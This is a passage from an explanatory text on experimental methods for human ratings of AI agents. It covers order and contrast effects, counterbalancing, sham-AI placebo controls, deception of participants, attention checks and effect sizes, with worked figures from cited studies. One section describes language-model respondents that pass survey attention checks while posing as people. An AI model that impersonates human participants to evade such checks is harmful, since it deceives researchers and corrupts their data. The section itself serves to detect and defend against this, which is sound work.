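| Group 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Group 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Group 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each agent now directly follows each of the others exactly once. With an odd number of agents, this generally takes two squares, so five agents need ten orders. Even this arrangement can't remove contrast, because a good agent still always follows worse ones and a bad agent better ones.

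Researchers can also draw a random order for each rater. This is simple to program and works well with hundreds of people, but small groups can easily end up unbalanced. If 14 raters each toss a coin to decide which of two agents comes first, there is an 18% chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4. In the example with a 0.4-point position effect, ten raters who saw A first and four who saw B first would give an average difference of 0.33 instead of 0.5. Averaging within each order and then across the two orders gives 0.5 again.

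A washout task is an unrelated activity, such as a puzzle, that a player does between sessions with two agents so that the first agent's influence has time to fade. The name comes from drug trials, in which patients wait for one drug to leave the body before they take another. The task may relieve tiredness or a bad mood, but it won't make a player forget the rules she has learned or how good the first agent was.

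Some conditions can't change places at all, which is why the experts in *EduPanel* always rated blind before they saw the AI's scores.

### A robot with two faces

Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, tested whether people judge a cute robot less harshly. Fourteen people watched recordings of a robot arm trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place, and pressed one key to praise the robot and another to criticise it. Each person judged four recordings with a cute face on the robot's screen and four with a control face, which had smaller eyes placed higher up. They also rated each robot's cuteness from 1 to 5.

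The cute robot averaged 4.0 and the control 2.79, a gap of 1.21 points (p < 0.01). Eggers and colleagues also report the averages by position:

| Face | Seen first | Seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Cute | 3.71 | 4.29 |
| Control | 3.14 | 2.43 |
| Gap | 0.57 | 1.86 |

The gap was more than three times as large for robots that people saw second. Eggers and colleagues suggest that people used the first robot as a baseline for rating the second, which would be a contrast effect.

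The gap between the two faces was almost the same in both orders, as in the worked example. People who saw the cute face first rated it 1.28 points above the control (3.71 − 2.43), and people who saw the control face first rated the cute one 1.15 points above it (4.29 − 3.14). A researcher who checked only whether the gap was similar in both orders would have seen nothing wrong.

These figures are very uncertain. The averages are consistent with seven people starting on each face. On that assumption, a 95% interval for the first-encounter gap is about −0.6 to 1.8, so the first ratings alone aren't enough to establish that the cute face looked cuter. The interval for the second-encounter gap is about 0.5 to 3.2. The difference between the two gaps is 1.29, with a rough interval of −0.5 to 3.1 if each person's two scores were nearly unrelated, as the published test result implies.

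A difference in generosity between the two groups could also explain the scores, without any contrast effect. The people who began with the control face gave an average of 3.71 across both robots, and the others gave 3.07. Assuming that the first group scored every robot 0.32 points above the overall average for its face, and the second group 0.32 points below it, predicts all four averages in the table to within 0.04 points. With seven people in each group, a difference of this size is quite possible by chance.

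The cuteness scores were only a check that the faces worked as intended. On the main question, people gave the cute robot 2.65 times as much praise as criticism and the control 1.71 times as much. The difference fell just short of significance in a one-sided test (p = 0.061). If contrast exaggerated how cute the faces looked, it may have exaggerated this difference too. Eggers and colleagues recommend a washout task between the two robots, but expect some influence to persist in any within-subject study.

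Their participants' general opinion of the robots followed a different pattern, averaging 3.86 for whichever robot came first and 3.35 for the second. If this is only an effect of position, splitting participants evenly between the two orders removes it from the comparison of faces.

### Two agents in four disguises

When raters meet the same agent twice, they may repeat their first verdict from memory. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tried to prevent this with a disguise. They had 287 people play a computer game in which a human and an AI agent catch moving targets for a shared score. They built five agents, from one that ignored what the player was trying to catch to several that kept out of the player's way. Each person played with two of them.

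The game had two blocks, one with at most 5 targets on the screen at once and one with at most 15. In each block, people played a three-minute round with each agent, rated both on eight statements such as "The bot was competent", and chose the one they preferred. The same two agents appeared in both blocks but had new names and colours in the second, so people had no reason to suspect that they were the same. The researchers counterbalanced the order of the agents and the order of the blocks.

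The disguise makes it harder to copy an old score, but players keep the skill and expectations they gained in the first block. People rated both agents side by side after playing with both, so even the score for the first agent could reflect a comparison with the second, which makes a first-encounter analysis of these ratings impossible.

Mayer and colleagues did estimate whether people favoured the agent they had met first. Their model of the choices has this form:

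log odds of choosing the first agent = bias + weighted differences between the two agents

The bias is the preference for the first agent that remains when both agents are equal on everything in the model. When the model used differences in people's questionnaire ratings, the bias in the crowded version of the game was 1.07, so people would choose the first of two identically rated agents about 75% of the time (95% interval 64% to 82%). In the version with few targets, the figure was 53%, which is consistent with no bias (50%).

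A second model makes it doubtful that the 75% reflects a strong preference for whichever agent came first. It used measures from the game, such as the scores and how often the agent took a target the player was after, and put the figure for the crowded version at only 56% (50% to 62%). Perhaps people rated the second agent slightly higher because the game was fresh in their minds, but didn't choose it more often to match. The first model would then need a large bias towards the first agent to reconcile the ratings with the choices.

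Because the orders were balanced, a preference for the first agent wouldn't systematically favour any of the five. This preference is also too small to explain the clearest result, that people chose the agent that ignored them in only 20% of its pairings when there were few targets and 23% when there were many.

### The last thing seen, or everything seen so far

When each rater sees only two agents, researchers can't tell whether the rater is reacting to the previous agent or to the whole session so far. A longer sequence can separate the two. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) used a longer sequence in a hiring experiment, though its 570 participants rated job applicants rather than AI systems.

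Everyone first rated the same four applicants, which let the researchers measure how severely each person rated. Participants then rated twenty more. For eight of these, each participant was randomly assigned to see photographs of ordinary people, retouched versions of those photographs, or AI-generated faces chosen for their attractiveness. The other twelve, mixed in among them, were real applicants who were the same for everyone. On a seven-point scale, people who saw the AI faces rated these twelve 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness than people who saw the ordinary photographs.

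To find out how this happened, the researchers added two terms to their model of the twelve ratings. In simplified form:

effect of the AI faces = constant + b × number of AI faces seen so far + c × (1 if an AI face came immediately before, otherwise 0)

The full model also adjusts for each applicant's position in the sequence. The coefficient c should be negative if people react to the last face they saw, and b should be negative if the influence builds up. The model can separate these two effects because a late applicant who follows another ordinary applicant comes after many AI faces, but not immediately after one.

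For hireability, b was −0.017 (p = 0.299) and c was +0.083 (p = 0.212), so neither differed clearly from zero. The results for trustworthiness were similar. A rough 95% interval for c on hireability runs from −0.05 to 0.21, so any extra penalty for coming straight after an AI face was probably small.

The evidence against a gradual build-up is weaker. Going from two AI faces to eight is estimated to change the rating by −0.10, but the data are consistent with anything from −0.3 to +0.1. Every participant had also seen at least two of the eight manipulated profiles before the first of the twelve test applicants. The AI faces may have set a new standard almost at once, and neither term would detect that.

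Alvero and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and it doesn't show what would happen with chatbots. But the design would suit an experiment with many agents. A warm-up agent that everyone rates, like the four shared applicants, would also help with the problem in the robot study by showing whether one group was more generous from the start.

Order can also matter within a single agent's record, when the agent behaves well at first and badly later, or the reverse. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research by Mahsan Nourani and colleagues, in which people who saw an AI's errors early came to mistrust it and people who saw its successes early relied on it too much. Those participants chose which examples to inspect and could not correct the AI.

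Pesenti and colleagues ran two larger experiments, with 713 people in total, in which participants could correct a supposed AI model. The model had drawn a box around the face in each of a series of blurred photographs, and participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, 359 people each saw the same 40 photographs, and the model was right on 60% of them. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third group.

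The order had a small effect on how closely people's boxes matched the model's, but no detectable effect on how accurate or trustworthy they rated the model. In the second experiment, participants believed that the model had been updated between two sessions, and the order of the sessions did not affect their agreement with it. Pesenti and colleagues planned for at least 330 people per experiment, enough for an 82% chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect, so they could have missed a smaller one. The photographs also gave people direct evidence on every trial, whereas a user who can't check an assistant's answers may depend more on her first impression.

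### Which question comes first, and which answer is on the left

The order of the questions can change ratings even when everyone sees the same agent. Much of the evidence comes from other kinds of rating. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which people labelled social media posts as hate speech, offensive language, or both. The share of posts with each label depended on which question came first. The paper also notes that opinion questions are more sensitive to such changes than factual ones, so "Was the assistant friendly?" is probably more at risk than "Did it give the correct date?".

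Order effects can be small. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019) analysed a Facebook survey that asked its questions in random order. It estimated the effect of a question's position separately from the effect of the question before it, and found that both were small.

An earlier question matters most when it suggests an answer to the next. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real ones from a discussion website. The same page asked them first which answer looked more like a real user's, and then which they would rather like or endorse. The instructions told them to treat the questions separately, but someone who has just decided that an answer is artificial may find it harder to endorse. The researchers randomised which answer appeared on which side so that a preference for one side wouldn't favour the AI, but the first question could still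 influence the second.

When two answers appear together, people may favour one side out of habit or because they read it first. The human evidence here suggests a weak effect. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of role-playing by language models, people voted for option B 43.6% of the time and for option A 39.2%, so B won 52.7% of the votes for either option. That could be a slight preference for the second option, though better answers may also have appeared as option B more often if they weren't assigned to sides at random.

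*PARIKSHA* (2024) used a stricter test, repeating 10% of its comparisons with the sides swapped. Human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. Some of the remaining reversals will come from carelessness or near ties rather than a preference for one side. To tell the causes apart, researchers can check whether the reversals mostly favour the same side.

A pair of formulas in *AgentLens* (2026) does this for average scores. The paper applies them to language models that judge coding agents, but they work equally well for people. Let s(A, B) be how strongly raters favour the left-hand answer when A is on the left and B on the right:

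real difference = (s(A, B) − s(B, A)) / 2

side effect = (s(A, B) + s(B, A)) / 2

Suppose raters score the left side 0.8 points higher than the right when A is on the left, and 0.2 points lower when B is on the left. Then A is better by 0.5 points, and being on the left adds 0.3.

Sometimes one position is also easier to choose. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built Copilot Arena to compare AI coding assistants. It shows programmers two suggestions, one above the other. They accept the top one with tab and the bottom one with shift and tab together. The tool therefore randomises which model's suggestion goes on top and records the position with every vote, so researchers can estimate how much the position mattered.

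Random placement stops a side preference from favouring one model, but the preference still pulls the results towards a tie. If raters pick a side out of habit in 30% of comparisons, and model B wins 80% of the rest, B's overall share is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports an extreme case with language models as the judges. Position determined 72% of one model's choices between certain product descriptions. That model picked the AI-written text 83% of the time when its choice was the same in both orders, but only 63% of the time overall.

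### Testing whether the order changed the comparison

An order-by-condition interaction means that the difference between two agents' ratings depends on the order in which raters see them. Researchers can test for it in two ways, which detect different problems. They can compare the difference between the agents across the two order groups, or compare the difference when each agent is seen first with the difference when each is seen second.

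| Case | Gap in each order group | Gap among first-seen and second-seen |
|---|---|---|
| Second position costs 0.4 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Contrast of 0.2 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.5 and 0.9 |
| Cute and control robots | 1.28 and 1.15 | 0.57 and 1.86 |

Comparing raters who saw the agents in different orders detects position effects, which counterbalancing removes anyway, but misses contrast effects that are equally strong in both directions. Comparing the ratings of agents seen first with the ratings of agents seen second detects these contrast effects.

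*Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) compared groups that saw two kinds of robot behaviour in different orders. Participants rated the behaviours on six scales, including warmth and competence, and no interaction between order and behaviour was significant (p-values from 0.18 to 0.98). The paper concludes that the two behaviours can be safely compared regardless of order. That conclusion is too strong, because both groups could have exaggerated the difference equally.

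To test for contrast, researchers add up each rater's two scores and compare the average totals of the two order groups. In the contrast example, the average total is 3.0 + 3.7 = 6.7 for raters who saw A first and 3.5 + 2.8 = 6.3 for the others. The difference of 0.4 equals the difference between the two gaps, 0.9 and 0.5.

This test is weak because it compares different people. With forty raters, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between each rater's scores, it would detect this contrast only about 11% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 600 raters. A non-significant result from a few dozen people, like the 32 in *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026), therefore does little to rule out such a contrast.

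If the gap between the two agents' ratings differs only between the order groups, researchers can average the two orders with equal weight. If the gap between first-seen agents differs from the gap between second-seen agents, they should report both. If B is rated higher in both positions, the ranking is probably right and only the size of the gap is uncertain. If B is rated higher in one position and lower in the other, a single average would be misleading, and the best next step is to recruit more raters who each meet only one agent.

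Researchers should decide before they see the data whether the first-encounter gap or the full comparison is their main result. If they use all the ratings unless the test for contrast is significant, they will tend to switch to first encounters when the first ratings are least typical, because the test is more likely to be significant when chance has made the first-encounter gap unusually different from the second-encounter gap.

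## Separate groups and control conditions

In a between-subject design, each rater sees only one version of an assistant, so no earlier version can influence their rating. If researchers assign raters at random, a difference between the groups' average ratings must come from the versions, from chance, or from something else the researchers did differently in the two groups.

Separate groups also make it harder for raters to guess what a study is about. Someone who rates a curt assistant and then a friendly one can easily tell that the researchers are interested in friendliness, and she may give the answer she thinks they want. Psychologists call this a demand effect. A rater who sees only the friendly assistant has nothing to compare it with, so she is less likely to guess what the researchers are studying.

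The main cost is that researchers need more people. As Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, explains, a within-subject design is efficient because it removes differences between people from the error. If r is the correlation between the scores that one rater gives to the two versions, equal precision requires:

raters needed in separate groups / raters needed if each rates both = 2 / (1 − r)

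If people's scores in the two conditions are uncorrelated, separate groups need twice as many raters as a design in which everyone rates both conditions, because each person supplies one rating instead of two. They need four times as many when the correlation (r) is 0.5 and ten times as many when it is 0.8.

Greenwald also points out that separate groups don't remove context effects, because a single condition has its own context. The best-known objection to between-subject ratings starts from this point.

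### Why people rated 9 as larger than 221

In 1999 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked one group of people to rate how large the number 9 is and another group to rate 221, on a scale from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"). The group that judged 9 gave the higher average. Birnbaum proposed that people compared 9 with other single-digit numbers, among which it is large, and 221 with other three-digit numbers, among which it is small. If so, when separate groups rate different things, the higher rating may not indicate which thing is greater.

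*Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2019) tested this explanation with 444 people in four groups. Two groups used Birnbaum's 1-to-10 scale and instructions, and two moved a slider that showed no numbers. The researchers converted the slider positions to the same range.

| Scale | Average rating of 9 | Average rating of 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum's numbers from 1 to 10 | 6.10 | 4.51 |
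| Slider without numbers | 2.61 | 3.79 |

Birnbaum's result, that people judge 9 to be larger than 221, recurred on his own numbered scale, but on the slider 221 was judged larger. Of the 110 people who judged 9 on the numbered scale, 60 rated it exactly 9. They had apparently taken the scale for the range of numbers being judged, a mistake nobody could make with 221 because it was off the scale. In a second experiment, people using a scale from 1 to 1,000 also judged 221 to be larger, giving it an average rating of 218, against 29 for 9.

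The famous example is therefore mostly a product of a confusing scale, but comparisons between separate groups can still mislead. Using only the slider, Leong and colleagues found that separate groups rated −2 as larger than 2 (2.37 and 1.58) and 9 as larger than 009 (2.43 and 1.94). A minus sign makes people think of negative numbers, and leading zeros make them think of three-digit numbers.

Two AI agents can change places in the same way. Suppose one group rates a simple telephone assistant, A, and another rates a research assistant, B, for helpfulness. On a true scale from 0 to 100, A deserves 40 and B deserves 70. People compare A with the recorded menus it replaced and B with the best research tools they know, and they rate according to this rule:

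rating = 3 + (helpfulness − average helpfulness of the comparison) / 20

| Agent | True helpfulness | Average of the comparison | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 4.0 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 2.5 |

Assistant A wins by 1.5 points. If both groups had compared their agent with something worth 50, A would have received 2.5 and B 4.0. Random assignment can't prevent this reversal, because the comparison depends on the agent, whoever does the rating. A larger sample would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

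It's unclear how often this happens in ratings of AI. In the slider experiments, 9 and 221 weren't different enough to cause a reversal, which required a strong cue such as a minus sign. Two versions of the same chatbot with the same introduction will probably bring the same comparison to mind. The risk is greater when the agents differ in kind, or when one introduces itself as an expert and the other as a beginner.

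### Giving every group the same comparison

A warm-up assistant that both groups rate first shows whether one group is harsher and gives everyone a common standard. It can also shift later ratings towards or away from its own, so it must be identical for both groups. Even then, it may shrink or exaggerate the difference between the groups' later ratings.

A clearer scale also helps. With a label like "very helpful", raters must choose for themselves what to compare the AI with, whereas they can check whether it "solved the problem without any correction from me". The wording needs testing, since the labels at the ends of Birnbaum's scale seem to have caused much of the confusion they were supposed to prevent.

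A third option is to run both designs. Raters who see both agents suffer from carry-over and guesswork, while raters who see only one may lack a common standard. If B wins in both designs, neither weakness is likely to explain the result. If B wins only when the same people see both agents, researchers should find out what people compare B with before they trust either result.

Researchers can also replace or supplement the rating with a choice, provided everyone has the same alternative. McKee, Bai and Fiske did this in the last of their three studies of the coin-collecting game. In the first two, with 101 and 99 people, players met all four agents and said after every second game which of their last two partners they preferred. In the third, 301 people each played one game with one randomly chosen agent and rated it. They then learned there would be another game and chose whether to play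 it with the same agent or alone.

Playing alone was the same alternative for everyone, so players didn't need to imagine other agents. The choice also had consequences, because players earned money for their points and had to play the game they had chosen. Someone who wants to please the researchers can easily call an agent warm, but choosing to play with an agent she dislikes may cost her money.

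McKee and colleagues then compared three ways of predicting the choice. The table gives two measures of fit. AIC falls as the fit gets closer and rises with every extra quantity a model estimates, so lower is better. R² is a rough counterpart of the share of variation explained, so higher is better.

| Information used to predict the choice | AIC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent the player met | 372.5 | 0.188 |
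| The player's own score | 390.5 | 0.101 |
| Ratings of warmth and competence | 356.2 | 0.242 |

Ratings predicted whether players stayed better than either the score or the agent's identity did. Each extra point of rated warmth multiplied the odds of staying by 2.10 (95% interval 1.69 to 2.65), which corresponds to a 68% chance of staying instead of 50%.

The choice therefore gives some evidence that warmth ratings measure more than politeness. But players had just filled in the ratings and may have wanted to act consistently with them. Perceived warmth was also not randomised, so a player who enjoyed the game for other reasons might have rated the agent as warm and stayed.

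In the first two studies, players tended to prefer agents they rated as less competent, after controlling for warmth. In the third, perceived competence had no detectable relationship with whether players chose to stay with the agent (p = 0.88). McKee and colleagues say they changed one variable at a time, but the third study differed from the second in four ways. Players made a choice instead of stating a preference, played with one agent instead of several, played one game instead of twelve, and had playing alone as the alternative instead of another agent. Any of these changes could explain why the relationship disappeared.

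The main result for warmth held in both designs. Even people who had met only one agent rated it as warmer if it had been trained to increase both players' scores, so the difference doesn't depend on players comparing agents.

### Hidden scores and hidden names

A control condition should lack only the feature that researchers are testing. To measure the influence of a visible quality score, they can randomly show it to half the raters and hide it from the rest. If both groups rate the same answers, differences in the answers can't explain a gap in the ratings. The gap could still come from having any extra line on the page, which may make raters read faster or take the task more seriously. A third group that sees an irrelevant number in the same place, such as the length of the answer, would test this. A hidden-score group can't show whether raters followed the score out of habit or because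 they reasonably trusted it.

Blinding means keeping information about the conditions from people whose expectations could influence the result. Raters should not know which company made a model or which version is new. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock gave 48 people pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically, differing only in appearance and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". Up to 77% of participants preferred the product labelled "new", and they also rated the search engine higher with that label. If a company tells testers which chatbot is the update, a majority could therefore prefer it even if it is no better.

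Removing names rules out the effect of the label, but raters may still recognise a model by its style. To check for this, researchers can ask raters at the end to guess which model they had and see whether they guess better than chance. The people who run the sessions need to be blinded too, because a laboratory supervisor who knows that the next condition is the impressive one may introduce it with more enthusiasm.

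### Sham AI

Blinding fails when users can see that one condition includes an AI and the other doesn't. Medicine deals with a similar problem by giving some patients an inactive pill. Studies of AI can use a sham AI, a system that people believe is helping them although it does nothing. A placebo effect is an improvement that comes from this belief.

Suppose users rate their experience 3.0 without an AI, 3.4 with a sham AI and 3.6 with the real one. Without the sham condition, we would attribute the full 0.6-point increase to the AI, when we can attribute 0.4 points to expectations and only 0.2 to what the system does. This calculation assumes that users expect as much from the sham as from the real AI throughout, which may stop being true once the real one visibly works.

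*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) compared sham AI systems with no AI in two online experiments. Participants unscrambled letters into words. Some read that an AI was tracking their heart rate and facial expressions through the webcam and choosing puzzles to suit them. The program actually didn't use the video and presented the puzzles in random order.

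In the first experiment, separate groups worked with the webcam sham (78 people), with a sham AI that supposedly responded to their errors (93), or without AI (84). The group with the error-based sham rated its performance higher than the group without AI did, both in advance and afterwards. The webcam sham had no significant effect on either rating. In the second experiment, 75 people did puzzles both with and without the webcam sham, in counterbalanced order. Averaged over the ratings before and after the puzzles, they rated their performance 4.31 out of 7 with the sham and 2.93 without it. The difference was clear in both ratings, although they solved almost the same share of the puzzles (61.2% and 60.8%).

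The same sham raised ratings in the second design but not in the first. The second design's greater sensitivity can't fully explain this, because Kosch and colleagues calculated that the data for the ratings after the first experiment's puzzles favoured no difference over a difference by about six to one. People who work both with and without an AI can see that the researchers expect the AI to help, so part of the second result may be a demand effect. The second experiment also used different puzzles and added a fake calibration of the AI, which may have contributed to the difference.

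Later experiments suggest that people have high expectations of AI and that negative descriptions do little to lower them. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) had 64 people identify letters flashed on a screen, with a sham AI supposedly active in one half of the session. The researchers told 33 participants that the system was unreliable, worsened performance and increased stress, but both groups still expected to do better with it. Participants responded slightly faster when they thought it was on (604 milliseconds against 611), but practice made a larger difference, with responses 23 milliseconds faster in the second half than in the first.

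High expectations don't always lead to high ratings. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. In one condition the researchers said that an AI was predicting and smoothing the students' movements, in another they said that an AI was adjusting the mouse using a sensor under the student's left hand, and in a third they made no such claim. The table gives the students' expectations before each task and their ratings after it.

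| Condition | Expected performance (1 to 7) | Workload (0 to 100) | Usability (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.61 | 39.2 | 83.2 |
| Predictive AI | 5.57 | 37.6 | 82.7 |
| AI with a sensor | 5.64 | 35.7 | 73.3 |

The claims raised expectations by about two points, but workload and usability didn't improve. Students rated the most elaborate sham lowest on usability. One test found a significant difference in usability (p = 0.02), but another, better suited to these data, did not (p = 0.10). If the drop is real, a likely reason is that students had to keep one hand on the sensor. Because that sham added a physical nuisance as well as a belief about AI, it is a poor control for expectations alone. The sham described only as smoothing the movements is the cleaner comparison.

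Robin Welsch, who worked on the puzzle and letter experiments, concludes in Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* that many studies may have been skewed in favour of AI systems. The evidence supports this for ratings people give before they use a system, but is mixed for ratings they give afterwards. A computer mouse, for example, may be so familiar that people trust their own experience over the claim that AI is helping. Researchers therefore can't subtract a standard placebo effect from a published result, and need a sham condition in their own experiment.

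### The dispute over deceiving participants

A sham AI usually requires researchers to lie to participants. Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, describes how academic fields differ on whether this is acceptable. Experimental economists effectively ban false statements to participants, and journals in the field rarely publish studies that contain them. Psychologists allow them if an ethics board approves and participants learn the truth afterwards. Researchers who study how people use computers have no norm against deceiving participants in this way.

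Economists object to deception mainly on practical grounds, because participants who suspect a lie behave differently and the researchers no longer know what they are measuring. Deception also affects later studies, since many crowd workers take part in studies every day and will believe the next researcher less after several have admitted lying to them. Collins adds that findings about a fake AI apply to real ones only if participants believed it was real and it behaved like a real one, and researchers rarely test either.

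One of Collins's examples shows how lying to participants can also make results harder to interpret. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) wanted to study anchoring on an AI's advice. They told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched this figure. In the main task, the predictions participants saw were right only 58.3% of the time. Collins objects that people who followed the advice had been given good reason to trust it, so their reliance isn't evidence of a bias.

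Defenders of deception reply that it gives researchers control. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) used invented advice that was 75% accurate so they could choose which mistakes the supposed AI would make. The argument is stronger for a sham, since nobody can measure the effect of a false belief unless someone holds it. Von Felten and colleagues left out a mouse with real AI assistance because students who had felt real help might have carried that experience into the other conditions.

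Researchers can avoid lying to participants for some purposes. Logg and colleagues (2019) described the same figure, an average of earlier participants' estimates, either as that average or as the output of an algorithm. Both descriptions were technically true, though Collins doubts that people picture an average when they read "algorithm". Researchers can also copy drug trials by telling everyone that they will get either a working AI or an inactive one, without saying which. This still controls for expectations, but people who know they may have the inactive version will probably expect less than ordinary customers do.

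### Checking that raters noticed and believed

A manipulation check tests whether raters noticed the feature that researchers varied. If half of them never looked at the quality score above an answer, a true effect of 0.4 points on those who saw it becomes an average effect of 0.2 across all raters. A check can rule out the explanation that ratings didn't change because nobody noticed the difference, but it can't show why ratings changed among people who did notice.

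In the letter experiment, Kloft and colleagues asked participants whether they had believed that an AI was adjusting the pace. Of the 64 participants, 27 said yes, 27 said partially and 10 said no. They answered after the researchers had revealed the trick, and some may have been reluctant to admit being fooled, so more of them could have believed it. The small gain in speed didn't depend on their answers.

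Checking whether participants understand a description can change their ratings. Kloft and colleagues gave the negative description to 90 more people online and asked them questions about it. They let 44 continue regardless of their answers and required the other 46 to get every answer right first. The second group expected less of the AI, rating their likely performance with it 4.59 out of 7, compared with 5.11 in the first group, although both averages were above the neutral 4. Having to study the negative description evidently made it more effective. A company that tests whether users understand a warning may therefore overestimate how well the warning works on people who take no test.

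Researchers often exclude people who fail a check, which can undo random assignment. If one group reads a harder description, more of its less attentive members will fail, leaving that group more careful than the other. Kosch and colleagues excluded 75 of 369 participants from their first puzzle experiment for wrong answers about the study. The risk was probably small there, because everyone had read the descriptions of all three conditions. It is safer to ask such questions before assigning people to groups, or to also report the result for everyone assigned. The check must also come at the same point in every condition, or it becomes another difference between them.

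### Catching careless raters

Some raters click through a task without reading it. Their ratings add noise, and these raters may be more common in one condition if it is more boring than the other. Researchers catch them with items where they can predict an attentive rater's response. They may repeat an item later in the session, or damage a good answer, for example by shuffling its sentences, and check whether raters prefer the intact version.

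A repeated item often catches a rater who clicks at random, because she contradicts herself, but it misses one who gives everything a 3. A damaged item catches both. Passing shows only that a rater was paying enough attention to notice obvious damage, and she may still miss a subtle factual error or be swayed by a visible score.

Suppose each rater sees five pairs of answers, each with one intact answer and one damaged answer. A careful rater picks the intact answer 95% of the time, and a careless one picks at random.

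| Rule for keeping a rater | Careful raters kept | Careless raters kept |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 right | 77% | 3% |
| At least 4 of 5 right | 98% | 19% |
| At least 8 of 10 right | 99% | 5% |

Requiring a perfect score on five items would exclude almost a quarter of the careful raters. Using ten items and allowing some mistakes works much better, but makes the session longer. Researchers should fix the rule before they see the ratings, so that they can't choose whichever rule favours the result they hoped for. Damaged items can also serve as a positive control, by showing that the rating question detects a known difference.

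### Participants that may be software

Attention checks are meant to catch participants who don't read the questions. A language model that fills in an online study on someone's behalf reads everything, follows the instructions and gives consistent answers. Sean Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an automated respondent of this kind that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. A high pass rate is therefore no longer good evidence that the participants were people.

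This is a particular problem when the study is about AI, because language models have their own biases. In Haverals and Martin's experiment with passages labelled as human or AI writing, swapping the labels changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and language models' choices by 34.3. If one in five supposed participants had been a model, the measured effect would have been 0.8 × 13.7 + 0.2 × 34.3 = 17.8 points, almost a third larger than the effect on people. Random assignment would not have prevented this, because it would have put models in every group.

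Researchers can record typing and mouse movements, hide an instruction in the page where only software will read it, or ask for a short video call. These measures rule out simple automation, but not a person who reads the question and copies the answer from a chatbot, and software can learn to imitate human typing. The strongest protection is to watch people work, as von Felten and colleagues did by testing their students one at a time in a laboratory. This limits the number of participants and usually their variety, and nearly all of these students came from technical subjects.

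### Crossing score visibility with order

Researchers can test two suspected influences in one experiment with a 2×2 design, which combines two versions of one feature with two versions of another to make four groups. Suppose they want to know how visible quality scores and presentation order affect how raters compare assistants A and B. They randomly assign 160 raters to four groups of 40, and every rater scores both assistants. Half the raters see A first and half see B first. In each half, 40 raters see the quality scores (3.2 for A and 4.2 for B) and 40 don't.

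The table gives each group's average for B minus its average for A.

| | A first | B first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores hidden | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Scores visible | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.75 | |

A main effect is the effect of one feature averaged over both versions of the other. The main effect of visibility is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 points, so showing the scores increases B's lead. The main effect of order is 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.4 points, so B's lead is larger when raters see B first. This would happen if whichever assistant came first gained 0.2 points. A contrast effect that is equally strong in both orders would not change the main effect of order.

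Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Showing the scores adds 0.3 points to B's lead when A comes first and 0.7 when B comes first, so the interaction is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Perhaps raters who see a high score at the start adopt it as their standard for the session. If the interaction is real, researchers should report the two effects separately, because the average effect of 0.5 points is too high for one order and too low for the other.

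Interactions are harder to establish than main effects. If B's lead varies between raters with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.16 for each main effect and 0.32 for the interaction. The main effects are about 3 and 2.5 standard errors from zero, but the interaction is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, a difference that chance could easily produce. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the main effects would take four times as many raters.

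A main effect near zero can also result from two large effects that cancel out. The first experiment by Leong and colleagues used a 2×2 design that varied the number being rated (9 or 221) and the scale (numbered or slider). Averaged over both scales, the ratings of 9 and 221 did not differ significantly (4.36 and 4.15, p = 0.40). But 9 scored 1.59 higher than 221 on the numbered scale and 1.18 lower on the slider.

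## Stating the size of an effect

Suppose that in an experiment with 10,000 raters in each group, a visible quality score raises ratings by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. In a smaller experiment, with 20 raters in each group, raters score an assistant 0.5 points higher when they see it first. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the p-value is about 0.0004 for the visible score and 0.12 for the order. A company that looked only at p-values would hide the score and ignore the order, although the estimated order effect is ten times as large.

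A p-value depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data, so a tiny effect can be highly significant if enough people take part. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) gives the American Statistical Association's position that a p-value doesn't measure the size or importance of an effect. The 95% confidence intervals are more useful here. The interval for the visible score runs from 0.02 to 0.08 points, so the effect is real but hardly matters. The interval for condition order runs from −0.14 to 1.14 points, so the order might make no difference or shift ratings by a full point.

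### One difference, four numbers

Raw scale points are the easiest measure to understand. If version B of an assistant scores 0.3 points higher than version A, a reader who knows the scale can judge whether that matters. But 0.3 points is a smaller difference on a scale from 0 to 100 than on a scale from 1 to 5.

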